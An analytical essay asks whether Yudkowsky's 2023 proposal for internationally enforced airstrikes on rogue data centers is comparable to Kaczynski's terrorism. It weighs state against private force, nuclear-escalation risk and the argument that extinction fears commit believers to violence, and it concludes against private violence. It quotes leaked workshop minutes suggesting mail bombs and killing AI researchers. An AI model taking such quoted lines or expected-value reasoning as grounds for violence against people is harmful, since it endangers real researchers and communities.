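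He is right about the quotation marks, but less clearly right about the verb, since an airstrike on a building is a bombing in ordinary English. The short version, "Bomb the data centers," is an order that anybody could carry out tomorrow against any data center, whereas Yudkowsky was describing what governments should be prepared to do to one particular building, in a world where they had already agreed to ban such buildings.

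Sympathetic readers have often wished that Yudkowsky had left out the airstrikes. Governments that propose a new criminal law don't usually describe what the police will do to someone who barricades himself in. Yudkowsky gave several reasons for being blunt. Many treaties go unenforced, and he wanted this one to be enforced. If he had not mentioned enforcement, the same critics would have called him naive. He also took from George Orwell the principle that a writer who advocates force should not use euphemisms for it, because readers can't judge whether a policy justifies the force it requires unless they are told what that force is.

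John Alioto, the engineer who debated Shapira in April 2026, thought this bluntness was a terrible mistake and used Kaczynski to explain why. Alioto had been at Berkeley during the bombings. He argued that nobody can ever credit the Unabomber with a good idea, because the violence invalidated everything he might have said. He told Shapira to be like Carl Sagan, the astronomer who campaigned against nuclear weapons with arguments, rather than the Weather Underground, a militant group that planted bombs in the 1970s. Alioto was warning about what violent language does to a cause. He did not claim that Yudkowsky shared Kaczynski's views or had done anything similar.

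### The case for calling it terrorism

Critics seldom set out the argument from the airstrike passage to the Unabomber in full. It needs something like these steps:

1. Yudkowsky proposed destroying data centers.
2. Destroying data centers is violence.
3. Ideological violence against technology is terrorism.
4. Kaczynski was a terrorist of this kind, so Yudkowsky resembles him.

The 2023 proposal was for a ban, backed by a threat to destroy any data center built in defiance of it. Shapira described the policy as a tree of possibilities in which one unfortunate branch ends in an airstrike. He agreed that the strike would be violence, but thought it misleading to call the whole tree a call for violence. Taxes and fishing quotas are also backed by the threat of force, and hardly anyone would object to applying the same reasoning to them.

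Alioto replied that the branch was far too easy to reach. Yudkowsky had made no exception for allies and had not mentioned the people who work in data centers. If there were too many GPUs in a data center underneath the Kremlin, the policy as written would require an airstrike on the Kremlin. Yudkowsky himself had also given away part of the defense. In a note he added to the article on March 30, 2023, he wrote that threatening force and never having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. If he believes that, he can't get much comfort from the fact that the strike might never happen. (Most people would probably give him more credit here than he gave himself, because a threat that works kills nobody.)

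An airstrike is obviously violence in the plain sense of the word, but Yudkowsky's defense is that people ordinarily use the word more narrowly. Someone who says "I don't endorse violence" does not mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that all taxation should end. In the same note, he distinguished lawful from unlawful force, adding that lawful force can be wrong and unlawful force is occasionally right. He thought one could make a case for John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery. But he did not endorse shooting a city councilor over unjust housing rules, and thought the gunman would be misusing language if he said that the councilor had been violent first.

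*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* tries to explain to people with no interest in political philosophy why the difference between state force and private violence matters. When a state works well, its force is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of sources whose rules people can learn, so anyone who pays their taxes knows they won't be shot for not paying them. Private violence doesn't come from a short list of sources with known rules. This is a good account of why Kaczynski was so frightening. The owner of a computer store in Sacramento and the secretary who opened a parcel had no rule they could have followed to stay safe. A government publicly warned about a data center could avoid an airstrike by switching it off.

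One reader of the essay accepted that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism but denied that it always comes from states. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, for example, the Crown had been breaking the rules. The objection shows that official status alone doesn't make force legitimate, since states can be capricious and private groups can act on settled principles. But it gives little support to the comparison with Kaczynski, because his bombings were both private and unpredictable.

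Governments have never agreed on a comprehensive international definition of terrorism, partly because they disagree about whether states can commit it. The American statute that governs the State Department's annual reports on terrorism limits the term to premeditated, politically motivated violence against noncombatant targets "by subnational groups or clandestine agents". Kaczynski's bombings fit that definition, but an attack by an air force acting openly on its government's orders does not, even if the attack is a crime.

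Someone could reject the statute as a definition that states wrote to excuse themselves. Many philosophers do count states as terrorists when they attack civilians to frighten a population, as in the deliberate bombing of cities. On this broader view, whether an attack is terrorism depends on its purpose. The strike in Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to destroy a machine, and it would serve that purpose just as well if the building were empty. The threat of the strike is meant to frighten a foreign government, as is all military deterrence. Anyone who calls that threat terrorism must also apply the term to the nuclear policies of the United States, Britain and France. A few pacifists are willing to do so, but Yudkowsky's accelerationist critics generally aren't.

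The phrase "ideological violence against technology" blurs this further. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reviews the history of political violence against new technologies and the people responsible for them. Its examples are all private people or groups: the Luddites, the Earth Liberation Front, which committed arson, the Animal Liberation Front, which attacked university researchers, and Kaczynski. Armies also regularly destroy technology and often have an ideology, but people don't call an airstrike on a missile factory "anti-tech".

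The argument therefore fails at its third step, and the claimed resemblance to Kaczynski fails with it. Yudkowsky did call for states to threaten violence, and to carry out the threat if necessary. Critics have a much stronger case that this was reckless than that it was a call for terrorism.

### Countries that never signed

Yudkowsky compared his treaty to a law, but a treaty, unlike a law, binds only those who agree to it. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other except in self-defense or with the authorization of the Security Council. The Council could in principle authorize a strike on a data center in North Korea. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a strike on their own territory, and most of the world's advanced AI development happens in the United States and China.

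"Lawful force" poorly describes the hardest case the airstrike passage covers, a strike on a country that hasn't signed the agreement. In a March 31, 2023 note, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare in advance that it would strike a country outside one. He thought the situation was extraordinary enough to justify it. A coalition might try to justify the strike as self-defense, but most international lawyers would want evidence of an imminent attack, and a half-finished data center is not an imminent attack in any usual sense.

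A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* thought that the real problem was the precedent, and that arguing about the word "violence" missed the point. The commenter wrote that states had sometimes used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but had never signed a treaty to bomb anyone they thought had a reactor, and that nuclear weapons had spread much less than many experts feared. The commenter was not a pacifist and thought Israel had been right to bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

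The critics' other main argument is that an airstrike could lead to nuclear war. Vice pointed out that the countries racing to build AI were the United States and China, and that if either bombed a data center inside the other it "would start a war, full stop". Even a small chance of that war turning nuclear would far outweigh all of Kaczynski's crimes. Kaczynski killed three people, while a one percent chance of a war that kills 100 million amounts to a million expected deaths.

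Yudkowsky replied that critics had misread him. He had not suggested using nuclear weapons against anyone, and he still supported the taboo against using them first. The risk he had in mind was that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional strike. That answers the charge that he wanted to "nuke" data centers, but his proposal still risked deaths from retaliation. He also argued that being explicit makes war less likely, since countries tend to blunder into wars by misjudging what their rivals will fight over. If the allies would bomb a Russian data center, Russia should know that beforehand. He thought this would be true even if the data center were harmless, as long as the allies sincerely believed it was dangerous. He was probably right, but this ought to worry his supporters, because a coalition that had overestimated the danger would run the same risk of nuclear war for nothing.

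Some arithmetic shows where the disagreement lies. Let p be the probability that a strike leads to nuclear war, N the number of people such a war would kill, and q the amount by which the strike lowers the probability of human extinction. Counting only people now alive, about eight billion, the strike saves lives on average if

q × 8 billion > p × N

If p is 10 percent and N is one billion, the strike passes only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. Yudkowsky, who regards extinction as the obvious result of building such a system, would say that it easily passes. Someone who puts the danger from that data center at one in ten thousand would say that it fails by a factor of more than a hundred. Solana complained that the only violence in the scenario that wasn't speculative was the violence Yudkowsky had suggested. In terms of the formula, he was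 saying that nobody had given him a reason to think q was above zero. The value of q also depends on whether the rest of the ban is holding, since destroying one data center achieves little if ten others keep running. Many people would refuse to use a formula like this to decide the matter.

These objections are serious, and a person could reasonably conclude from them that the proposal was one of the most dangerous ideas ever published in a mainstream magazine. But the act they describe would be an illegal and possibly catastrophic war, not terrorism. Although Kaczynski murdered few people, he accepted that his revolution would kill far more. Critics who judge Yudkowsky's proposal by the deaths it might cause should compare it with that revolution as well as with Kaczynski's bombings.

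### Two answers on Twitter

The argument over the article led people to ask Yudkowsky hypothetical questions on Twitter, and two of his answers did him more harm than anything in *Time*. Someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly everything. He answered that there should be enough survivors, living close enough together and with enough food, to reproduce and carry on the species. Someone else asked whether he would have supported bombing the virus laboratory in Wuhan in 2019, given the suspicion that the Covid pandemic started there, and he entertained the idea of doing it in secret.

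Taken literally, the answer about survivors would permit the deaths of almost everybody. It follows from the view, which many people hold in a milder form, that it is better for some people to survive than for nobody to. But as a reply to "how many are allowed to die", it sounded like permission, and it's hard to blame anyone who took it that way. It also fits poorly with his March 30 note, in which he credited Orwell with caring about the actual number of dead bodies and said Orwell had a point.

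The Wuhan answer is more damaging to his defense. Everything he wrote in favor of state force depends on its being public, so that people can see it coming and avoid it, which they can't do with a secret bombing. A secret bombing would also come much closer to terrorism under the American statute, which includes violence by "clandestine agents". He had taken a more considered position in February 2023, before the article appeared, when he explained that by "violence" he meant individuals initiating force. He had also long favored an international ban on engineering more dangerous viruses, and so accepted in principle that police or soldiers might have to close a laboratory that defied it, as in his proposal for AI. The remark about secrecy doesn't fit that position, and critics can fairly ask which of the two he believes.

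Neither answer urged anyone to attack an AI company, and Yudkowsky has consistently denied calling for private terrorism. In his note of March 30, 2023, he wrote that describing a call for law as a call for violence might even encourage actual terrorists. In 2026 he said the airstrike passage had "absolutely not" been about "some guy with a truck bomb" who attacks one data center while all the others keep running. A few critics make a different accusation, that his beliefs would justify such an attack whatever he says.

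### Reactors and rival AI projects

Yudkowsky's own precedent was Israel's June 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The strike shows that a state can destroy a single facility in another country without setting off a general war, but it is a very poor model of lawful enforcement. Israel, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bombed a country that had, and the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, with the United States voting in favor. Yudkowsky thought that without the strike Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians disagree about this, and some believe the attack drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons program.

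In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed the nuclear sites of Iran, also a member of the treaty. Iran responded by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so neither case tests the part of Yudkowsky's proposal that frightens people most. Israel also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, some of them at home. Choosing individuals to kill because of their occupation is much closer to what Kaczynski did than anything in the *Time* article, and Iranian officials have long called such killings terrorism. American opponents called the strikes illegal, unconstitutional or reckless, but most people would have found it bizarre to compare the senators and columnists who supported the strikes to the Unabomber.

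A strike on a data center is no longer hypothetical. In April 2026 the Iranian news agency Tasnim reported that an airstrike on Sharif University in Tehran had damaged a computing center whose GPUs supported the country's AI work. The strike occurred during a war and had nothing to do with preventing superintelligence.

The closest comparison is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI that gave the rival permanent dominance. The threatened power would spy on the project, sabotage it covertly, attack it with cyberweapons and, if all else failed, bomb the data centers. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after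 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It says the great powers are already in this standoff and recommends that states make it more stable, for instance by building data centers far from cities.

"Superintelligence Strategy" goes further than Yudkowsky's proposal in some respects. Its plan requires no treaty, so a state could attack a project that broke no agreement, and much of the sabotage would be secret. Critics asked whether the threats would deter anyone, whether a state could tell how close its rival was to success, and whether the arrangement would make war more likely. They treated the paper as a contribution to strategic studies. If anyone prominent compared Schmidt to Kaczynski over it, the comparison didn't catch on.

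| | Who attacks | Warning | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kaczynski's bombs** | One man, in secret | None for the victims | To win attention for his ideas |
| **Yudkowsky's proposal** | An alliance of governments | Public and in advance | To stop a data center that defies a worldwide ban |
| **Osirak, 1981** | Israel | None | To stop a reactor that might have led to a bomb |
| ***Superintelligence Strategy*** | Any rival state | A general threat, though particular attacks may be covert | To stop a rival's bid for dominance |

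The difference in reception has some innocent explanations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang presented the attacks mainly as something states would do anyway in their own interest, while Yudkowsky was urging states to do something he thought they wouldn't. They used the dry language of deterrence for readers familiar with it, whereas he wrote in a popular magazine, described his partner's daughter losing her first tooth, and ended by telling the world to shut it all down. They also wanted the United States to stay competitive in AI, so accelerationists had less reason to be angry with them. The difference doesn't prove that any individual critic applied a double standard, since the people who attacked Yudkowsky in 2023 may never have read the later paper. But it suggests that the airstrikes were not the only thing they objected to.

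### The proposal since 2023

Yudkowsky restated the plan in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with his colleague Nate Soares, the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An international authority would monitor all large collections of advanced chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a very low threshold, under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 outside its supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data center anyway, the other powers would first explain how much this frightened them and ask the country to stop. If it refused, they would disable the data center by cyberattack, sabotage or a conventional strike, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation.

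*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes a hypothetical in which North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds a secret data center. Yudkowsky wrote that diplomats should tell the country, "Shut down your datacenter or it will be destroyed by conventional weapons". He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because it would know how that would end. He also cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states can hold back a dangerous technology for decades without a world dictatorship.

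The later versions are clearer than the *Time* article. They put diplomacy first, specify conventional weapons, and use the language of fear rather than punishment. A reader could no longer honestly conclude that Yudkowsky wants to use nuclear weapons. Using North Korea as the example also makes the plan easier to accept, since few governments would defend the country and the Security Council already forbids it to have a nuclear program. His example in 2023 was Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads and a Security Council veto, and the newer versions do not exempt it.

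## The argument that believing in AI extinction commits one to violence

Whatever Yudkowsky meant by his airstrikes, some critics think his beliefs commit him to private violence anyway. Written out in full, this consistency argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Preventing this outweighs almost any other harm.
3. Private violence against the people building AI would help to prevent it.
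4. So anyone who sincerely believes that AI will probably kill everyone should attack the people building it.

The critics take the first premise from the advocates and focus on the second. They seldom state the third, perhaps because it seems obvious that such an extreme act must achieve something. The second premise combines the widely accepted idea that extinction would be far worse than almost any crime with the idea, which many people reject, that comparing the sizes of two harms settles what a person may do.

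Advocates can't rebut the argument just by objecting to the word "probably". Even a 5 percent risk of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and most people would accept considerable harm to prevent those. A good reply has to challenge the second or third premise.

### Insincere or dangerous

Very few advocates have attacked anyone. Critics who accept the consistency argument explain this in two ways, which can't both be true of the same person.

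Some people conclude that the advocates don't mean what they say. In April 2026 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed an essay called "The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence". According to a copy of the discussion on frontpage, one user wrote that a person who really believed Yudkowsky would take direct action and "wouldn't just be posting on lesswrong", the online forum Yudkowsky founded. When others objected, he said he wasn't recommending violence. He thought the whole thing was "performative" and suspected that it existed to get money from rich donors.

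Without mentioning Kaczynski, The Dossier drew the opposite conclusion after the attack on Sam Altman's home. It accepted that the advocates' condemnations of violence seemed sincere but didn't think they solved the problem. If the threat is truly existential, it asked, "what moral framework permits you to only write strongly worded op-eds"? The Dossier argued that most AI safety advocates embrace utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total good and harm they do, and that for a consistent utilitarian a larger threat justifies a more extreme response. Advocates might campaign lawfully first, but if that failed and the companies kept releasing models, they would be left with an ideology that had "no logical ceiling on justified action".

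Both explanations assume that the advocates either don't believe the first premise or haven't yet followed all three to their conclusion. But the advocates may reject one of the other two. The Dossier wrote that no prominent advocate had answered its question, but Yudkowsky published a long answer, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, within days of the attack. The Dossier's account of the advocates' ethics is also doubtful. Utilitarianism is common among effective altruists, but the religious leaders who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 appeal are unlikely to be utilitarians.

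The charge of insincerity is also weak because a sincere believer will look for whatever is most likely to work, which may not be violence. Someone who can influence legislation by talking has little reason to attack buildings. Another Hacker News user pointed out that Yudkowsky had recently met Senator Bernie Sanders, who went on to propose a national moratorium on AI data centers. Yudkowsky wrote that when the people behind a proposed national ban asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added limits on exporting AI chips.

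Yudkowsky also complained about a cruder use of the argument, in which people conclude that the belief must be false because it would commit people to violence. This can't be right, because whether a machine would kill everyone depends on the machine, not on how frightened people might respond.

### Torres on utopia and utilitarianism

Émile Torres raised a similar worry from the left in 2023, in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*. Torres had spent about a decade promoting longtermism, an offshoot of effective altruism that gives great moral weight to the very long-term future, before turning against it in 2019. They now group longtermism with other overlapping ideologies under the name "TESCREALism". Torres argues that TESCREALism centers on a vision of posthumans who colonize space and run computer simulations containing trillions upon trillions of happy digital people.

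Torres thinks this vision becomes dangerous when combined with utilitarian reasoning. If the future could contain almost infinite value, even a tiny increase in the chance of reaching it is worth more than anything at stake today. Torres cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2013 that very small reductions in existential risk may be morally better than saving billions of actual lives. Someone who believes that paradise is within reach and that the end justifies the means has no obvious reason to rule out any action. Torres adds that many utopian movements have reasoned this way and left "a trail of destruction behind them".

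Torres first became worried in 2018 after reading *Here Be Dragons*, a book by Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar broadly sympathetic to longtermism. Häggström asked readers to imagine that the CIA tells the American president about a lunatic in Germany who is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Nobody knows who he is or where in Germany he is. Häggström wrote that a president who took Bostrom's argument to heart, and could do the arithmetic, might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

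Germany has about 83 million people. Counting only people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so bombing Germany would kill roughly ten thousand times as many people as it would be expected to save. Even a ruthless utilitarian would favor the bombing only if future people also counted and there would be more than about 83 trillion of them. Longtermists have proposed much larger future populations. So the thought experiment is a good argument against basing decisions about very small risks on enormous hypothetical populations, which is how Häggström used it.

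Häggström's scenario doesn't describe most AI safety advocates very well. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain without a ban, so he doesn't rely on a one-in-a-million chance. With a risk that high, the eight billion people now alive are more than enough to support the second premise, without any appeal to space colonies. A parent who joins PauseAI because she is afraid for her children may have no interest in digital people at all. The scenario also makes it certain that violence would work, since a bomb that kills everyone in Germany must kill the lunatic, but whether violence would work is the main thing in dispute about AI.

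Torres is right, though, that someone who judges every act only by its consequences has no fixed limit on what they might do. Torres's article quotes Simon Knutsson, another critic of longtermism, who wrote in 2019 that some people in effective altruism and existential risk circles seemed unusually ready to think killing could be morally right. He described the attitude as principled, analytical and chilling. This was one man's impression, and he had already become concerned for his safety.

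Haydn Belfield had replied to an earlier version of Torres's case in March 2021, in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. He conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were correct, but argued that newer versions of longtermism, especially the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, didn't face the same problems. In that book, Ord warned readers against acting without integrity for the sake of the cause, however slowly others were moving. Belfield also thought that most existential risk came from states and large companies, and much less from individuals and small groups. If he is right, the example of a lone lunatic in Germany is a poor guide to policy, whatever it shows about the philosophy.

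### The workshop notes

Torres's article also reported what may be the only known case of people in AI safety bringing up Kaczynski as a model, seriously or not. In February 2023, someone sent Torres the minutes of an invitation-only AI safety workshop held in Berkeley in late 2022. Under the heading "produce aligned AI before unaligned [AI] kills everyone", somebody had suggested, "Solution: be Ted Kaczynski." ("Aligned" AI has the aims its makers intended.) The minutes also included a proposal to build bombs in a cabin in Montana "and mail them to DeepMind and OpenAI lol" and, a few sentences later, the line "Strategy: We kill all AI researchers."

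The participants then discussed these ideas, at least briefly. According to Truthdig, they noted that such acts could be "harmful for AI governance", which Torres took to mean that the acts would damage AI safety's reputation. They also implied that killing all the researchers might prevent human-level AI from ever existing, and that the world would then lose the technology's potential benefits.

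All of this comes from Torres, who quoted fragments of the minutes. The source leaked them after seeing that Torres had received threats of violence for criticizing the movement, so neither the source nor the reporter was neutral. The quotations may still be accurate, but no participant appears to have confirmed, denied or explained them in public. Torres wrote that the workshop had initial funding from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, and that one organizer later worked at Yudkowsky's institute. The institute was not directly involved, though Yudkowsky reportedly went to a party afterwards.

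Torres admitted that it was unclear how serious the participants were. The "lol" suggests a joke, and people who list every possible strategy often include absurd ones. We also can't tell from one anonymous line in the minutes what the others in the room thought of it. But Torres thought it showed that talk of violence was becoming normal, and the joke, if it was one, depended on everybody present seeing the logic of the consistency argument. It's also uncomfortable that the objections Torres reports were about reputation and lost benefits, with no mention of murder being wrong, though perhaps nobody thought that needed writing down.

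A critic could fairly cite the minutes to show that some people in the field had thought of the argument themselves, but the minutes don't show that anyone accepted it. The remark about AI governance looks like the start of a reply to the argument.

### Whether an attack would help

Yudkowsky disputes the third premise. He argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence can't stop superintelligence, because a ban has to be effective everywhere. If AI were legal only in Iceland, an Icelandic data center could still produce a superintelligence that kills everyone. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire and replace him. If one government ruined its own leading AI company, others would buy the chips instead, since Nvidia already can't meet demand. No single researcher has unique knowledge either, so if the one who was going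 to make the next discovery died, someone else would make a different one a few months later.

He contrasts this with causes in which small successes add up. Stopping one coal-fired power plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In his view, stopping 5 percent of AI research would not reduce the casualties by 5 percent, because everybody would still die, only slightly later.

He also offers a test for people who find this hard to accept. If tomorrow's news were that police had arrested Yudkowsky for attacking an AI company's headquarters, would anyone conclude that AI had stopped forever? He says that critics of his position give him blank stares when he asks them this.

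The Dossier asked what advocates would do if lawful campaigning failed. Yudkowsky's answer is that desperation does not make violence work. Someone may offer his soul to the Devil, he wrote, but "the Devil is not buying". He also argued that nobody asks how certain a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before killing puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

A commenter on the same essay thought the puppy analogy made the argument too easy. Nobody believes that puppies cause cancer, but Altman has some influence over AI, and the person who attacked his home may have reasoned that getting rid of him would gain time. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking is connected to cancer, but killing smokers still wouldn't help his daughter.

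An attack could also make things worse. Yudkowsky expects a movement that turns violent to lose the sympathy of politicians and the public. He wrote, without giving figures, that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with functioning police. In the best-known research on the question, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns in the twentieth century succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. But those campaigns were trying to overthrow governments or win independence, so it's unclear how far the result applies to a campaign for a treaty on computer chips.

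Another commenter, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. He cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations. Violent protest lowered it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. On this evidence, a movement that turned violent would lose the support it could have gained peacefully, but it wouldn't necessarily end up less popular than it started. A skeptic replied that successful violent groups frighten people out of calling them violent, and that few academics would care to publish a paper concluding that violence works. (These are reasonable doubts, though they would apply better to an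 armed movement than to one man with a bottle of petrol.)

One Hacker News user thought that if somebody killed every leading AI executive and engineer, governments would take over the technology and protect it as they protected the Manhattan Project. Researchers would then work in secret, which is roughly the opposite of what AI safety advocates want.

Yudkowsky also points to accelerationists who have taunted advocates online for not being violent. He asks young people who are tempted to respond to consider why. If violence really threatened AI development, these accelerationists would be afraid of it, so the taunts suggest that they expect it to help their own side. The argument is clever and probably useful to put to an angry 20-year-old, but it assumes that the people posting taunts have thought about strategy, and some of them may just enjoy being unpleasant.

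### An example with invented numbers

Yudkowsky sometimes writes as if an attack would do nothing for AI safety. A commenter objected that saying "acts of individual violence don't help at all" is different from saying they "have lower EV" (expected value) than peaceful acts. The commenter thought the first claim might put off the people it is meant to persuade. PauseAI and many other advocates want to slow AI down because they think extra time is valuable. If an attack caused even a short delay, they would have to count the delay as some benefit.

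The question is how the benefit compares with the cost. All the numbers in this example are made up. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an effective treaty. With a treaty, the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and without one it is 50 percent, so the treaty would remove 40 percentage points of risk. An attack delays AI by a month, which gives safety researchers more time and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. But it also makes the cause look criminal, and the chance of a treaty falls from 20 percent to 18 percent. The overall change is

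change in risk = (fall in the chance of a treaty × risk the treaty would remove) − risk removed by the delay

which comes to (2 × 0.4) − 0.1 = 0.7 percentage points. The attack has made extinction more likely, and among eight billion people the increase amounts to 56 million expected deaths, on top of anyone the attacker killed.

Now suppose the attacker thinks the chance of a treaty is only 1 percent and that his attack would lower it to 0.9 percent. The calculation becomes (0.1 × 0.4) − 0.1, or minus 0.06 percentage points, so the attack seems to make the world slightly safer. Only his guess about diplomacy has changed. But governments might respond by moving AI research into guarded military laboratories, which could eliminate the month's delay. If he took that into account, the attack could look harmful again.

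The consequentialist reply depends on estimates that nobody can make precisely. On Yudkowsky's view of the industry, any delay from violence would achieve almost nothing, so violence is clearly not justified. But the reply is weakest for people who have lost all hope of a law, and they are the most likely to be thinking about violence. This is a problem for advocates who rely on the reply alone.

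### People who think they should kill for a good cause

Most people would be alarmed if someone told them he planned to kill a man because of a difference of 0.06 percentage points. Even if his calculation were correct, they would doubt that anyone in his position could be trusted to make it. This doubt suggests a reply that works even if some act of terrorism would in fact help.

Several people responded to Yudkowsky's case against violence by asking whether he would approve of terrorism if it were practical. According to a commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he answered that he hadn't said so, and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". There he argued that people evolved to find noble reasons for doing what benefits themselves. A man who seizes power, for example, usually believes he is doing it for the good of the tribe. In Yudkowsky's view, someone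 who concludes that a terrible act would be for the best has therefore most likely made a mistake, and should keep to the rule against it. He allowed that a perfectly reliable mind might not need such rules.

Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician with years alone to check his reasoning, and he was sure that the murders were worth it. They got his essay into a newspaper, but industrial society continued much as before. People with far better intentions also misjudge the effects of their actions. Many environmentalists opposed nuclear power, and their opposition may have made climate change worse. Killing is irreversible, whereas an activist who campaigns for a mistaken policy can change her mind later.

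This reply still concerns consequences, but it doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the treaty, because it gives people a reason to distrust any such guess that seems to justify murder. A critic could object that if people reason so badly about extreme stakes, perhaps they shouldn't trust the argument that AI will kill everyone either. Yudkowsky's confidence in that argument is one of the things that worries Torres. But being wrong about the danger does much less harm when the believer acts through public argument and legislation, because other people can check the reasoning and vote against the proposals.

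Another objection, raised by a reader on Hacker News, is that rules against violence make sense in "a regime of infinite games", in which everyone has to go on living together afterwards, but a person who thinks the game is about to end may not care about the long run. The same reader didn't think the attacks made sense even on the attackers' terms, because too many companies and governments were developing AI for one death to stop it.

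### Rules that forbid it whatever the stakes

Many people would refuse to murder an AI executive even if they knew it would work. They reject the second premise's assumption that comparing harms is enough to justify killing. In their view, a person has a right not to be murdered, and a better overall outcome does not permit others to override it.

Zvi Mowshowitz took this position in a post, "Political Violence Is Never Acceptable". He extended the rule to threats and hints of violence, with "No exceptions". A Hacker News user who linked to the post agreed. He believed that some things were immoral on their face, and he would rather fail or die than succeed by doing them, even if he had conclusive proof that they worked.

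Someone who thinks like this wouldn't attack anyone, whether the invented chance of a treaty was 20 percent, 1 percent or zero, and whether the invented delay was a month or a decade. So a person can be certain of extinction, sincere and consistent, and still remain peaceful, which refutes the claim that the belief by itself commits anyone to violence. The Dossier asked which moral framework permits an advocate to write op-eds instead of turning to violence, and the answer is the ordinary one in which murder is wrong.

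Many philosophers who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden to prevent a sufficiently great catastrophe, and the death of everyone is one if anything is. They would still need to know whether the killing would prevent the catastrophe, which depends on the same guesses about delays and treaties. Only an absolute rule against killing avoids those guesses completely, but it also forbids the killing in an imaginary case where one murder really would save eight billion people. Some people accept that. Others think it shows that the rule can't be quite right, and argue instead that nobody in real life could know they were in such a case.

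One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* rejected the rule altogether, writing that people who have no other recourse can be expected to defend themselves. Nobody should hope, the commenter added, that sane people will refrain from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone". But self-defense usually requires an imminent threat and no gentler way to stop it. An engineer who trains a model that might contribute to a dangerous one years later isn't an imminent threat, and campaigners have gentler options while they can still speak, vote, sue and lobby. Killing the engineer would probably not stop the threat either.

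Advocates who support states enforcing a treaty, as Yudkowsky does, can't appeal to a rule against all killing. Their rule has to be against private violence, and to defend it they have to distinguish lawful from unlawful force.

Yudkowsky chose to argue first that violence would not work, rather than that it was wrong. He thought a reply about good people having morals would convince only some readers, while "It would not work" was an answer for everybody. But the commenter who reported his exchange on Twitter noticed that long explanations of why terrorism would fail gave people the creeps when they came without a loud statement that it was wrong. Other advocates had said plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil, but admitted that this wasn't very persuasive to someone already considering it. Advocates can give both reasons, and probably should, since someone who doesn't care whether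 murder is wrong may still care whether it is useless.

### Other people with grave fears

People believe in many terrible dangers without anyone expecting them to become terrorists. Yudkowsky's example is nuclear war. In the years after 1945, it was normal to think that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them and kill millions of people. Those who believed this did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity. They knew such attacks would not stop other countries from wanting the bomb. Some of them instead spent decades helping to build an international system against proliferation.

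A Hacker News user cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many respectable people think an accident in one of these labs could kill millions. The user asked whether the logical next step for these people was to quit their jobs and become terrorists, and nobody in the thread said it was.

Some American conservatives used the same reasoning as The Dossier, about tyranny instead of extinction, when they blamed descriptions of Donald Trump as corrupt and a would-be autocrat for an alleged attempt on his life. *Calling Trump a Tyrant Is Not a Call to Violence* (Goddard, 2026) quoted the journalist Jonathan Chait, who replied that people can describe Trump this way without believing that anyone should kill him.

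Abortion may be the most revealing comparison. Millions of people sincerely believe that abortion kills innocent children on an enormous scale. Violence would also seem more effective against abortion than against AI because, as Yudkowsky observed, partial success is possible. A state that outlaws abortion may have a thousand fewer a year. By the logic of the consistency argument, opponents of abortion have a better reason to attack clinics than AI safety advocates have to attack data centers. A few opponents of abortion have bombed clinics and murdered doctors. Nearly all the others have prayed, marched, voted and gone to court, and very few people take this as proof that they don't really oppose abortion.

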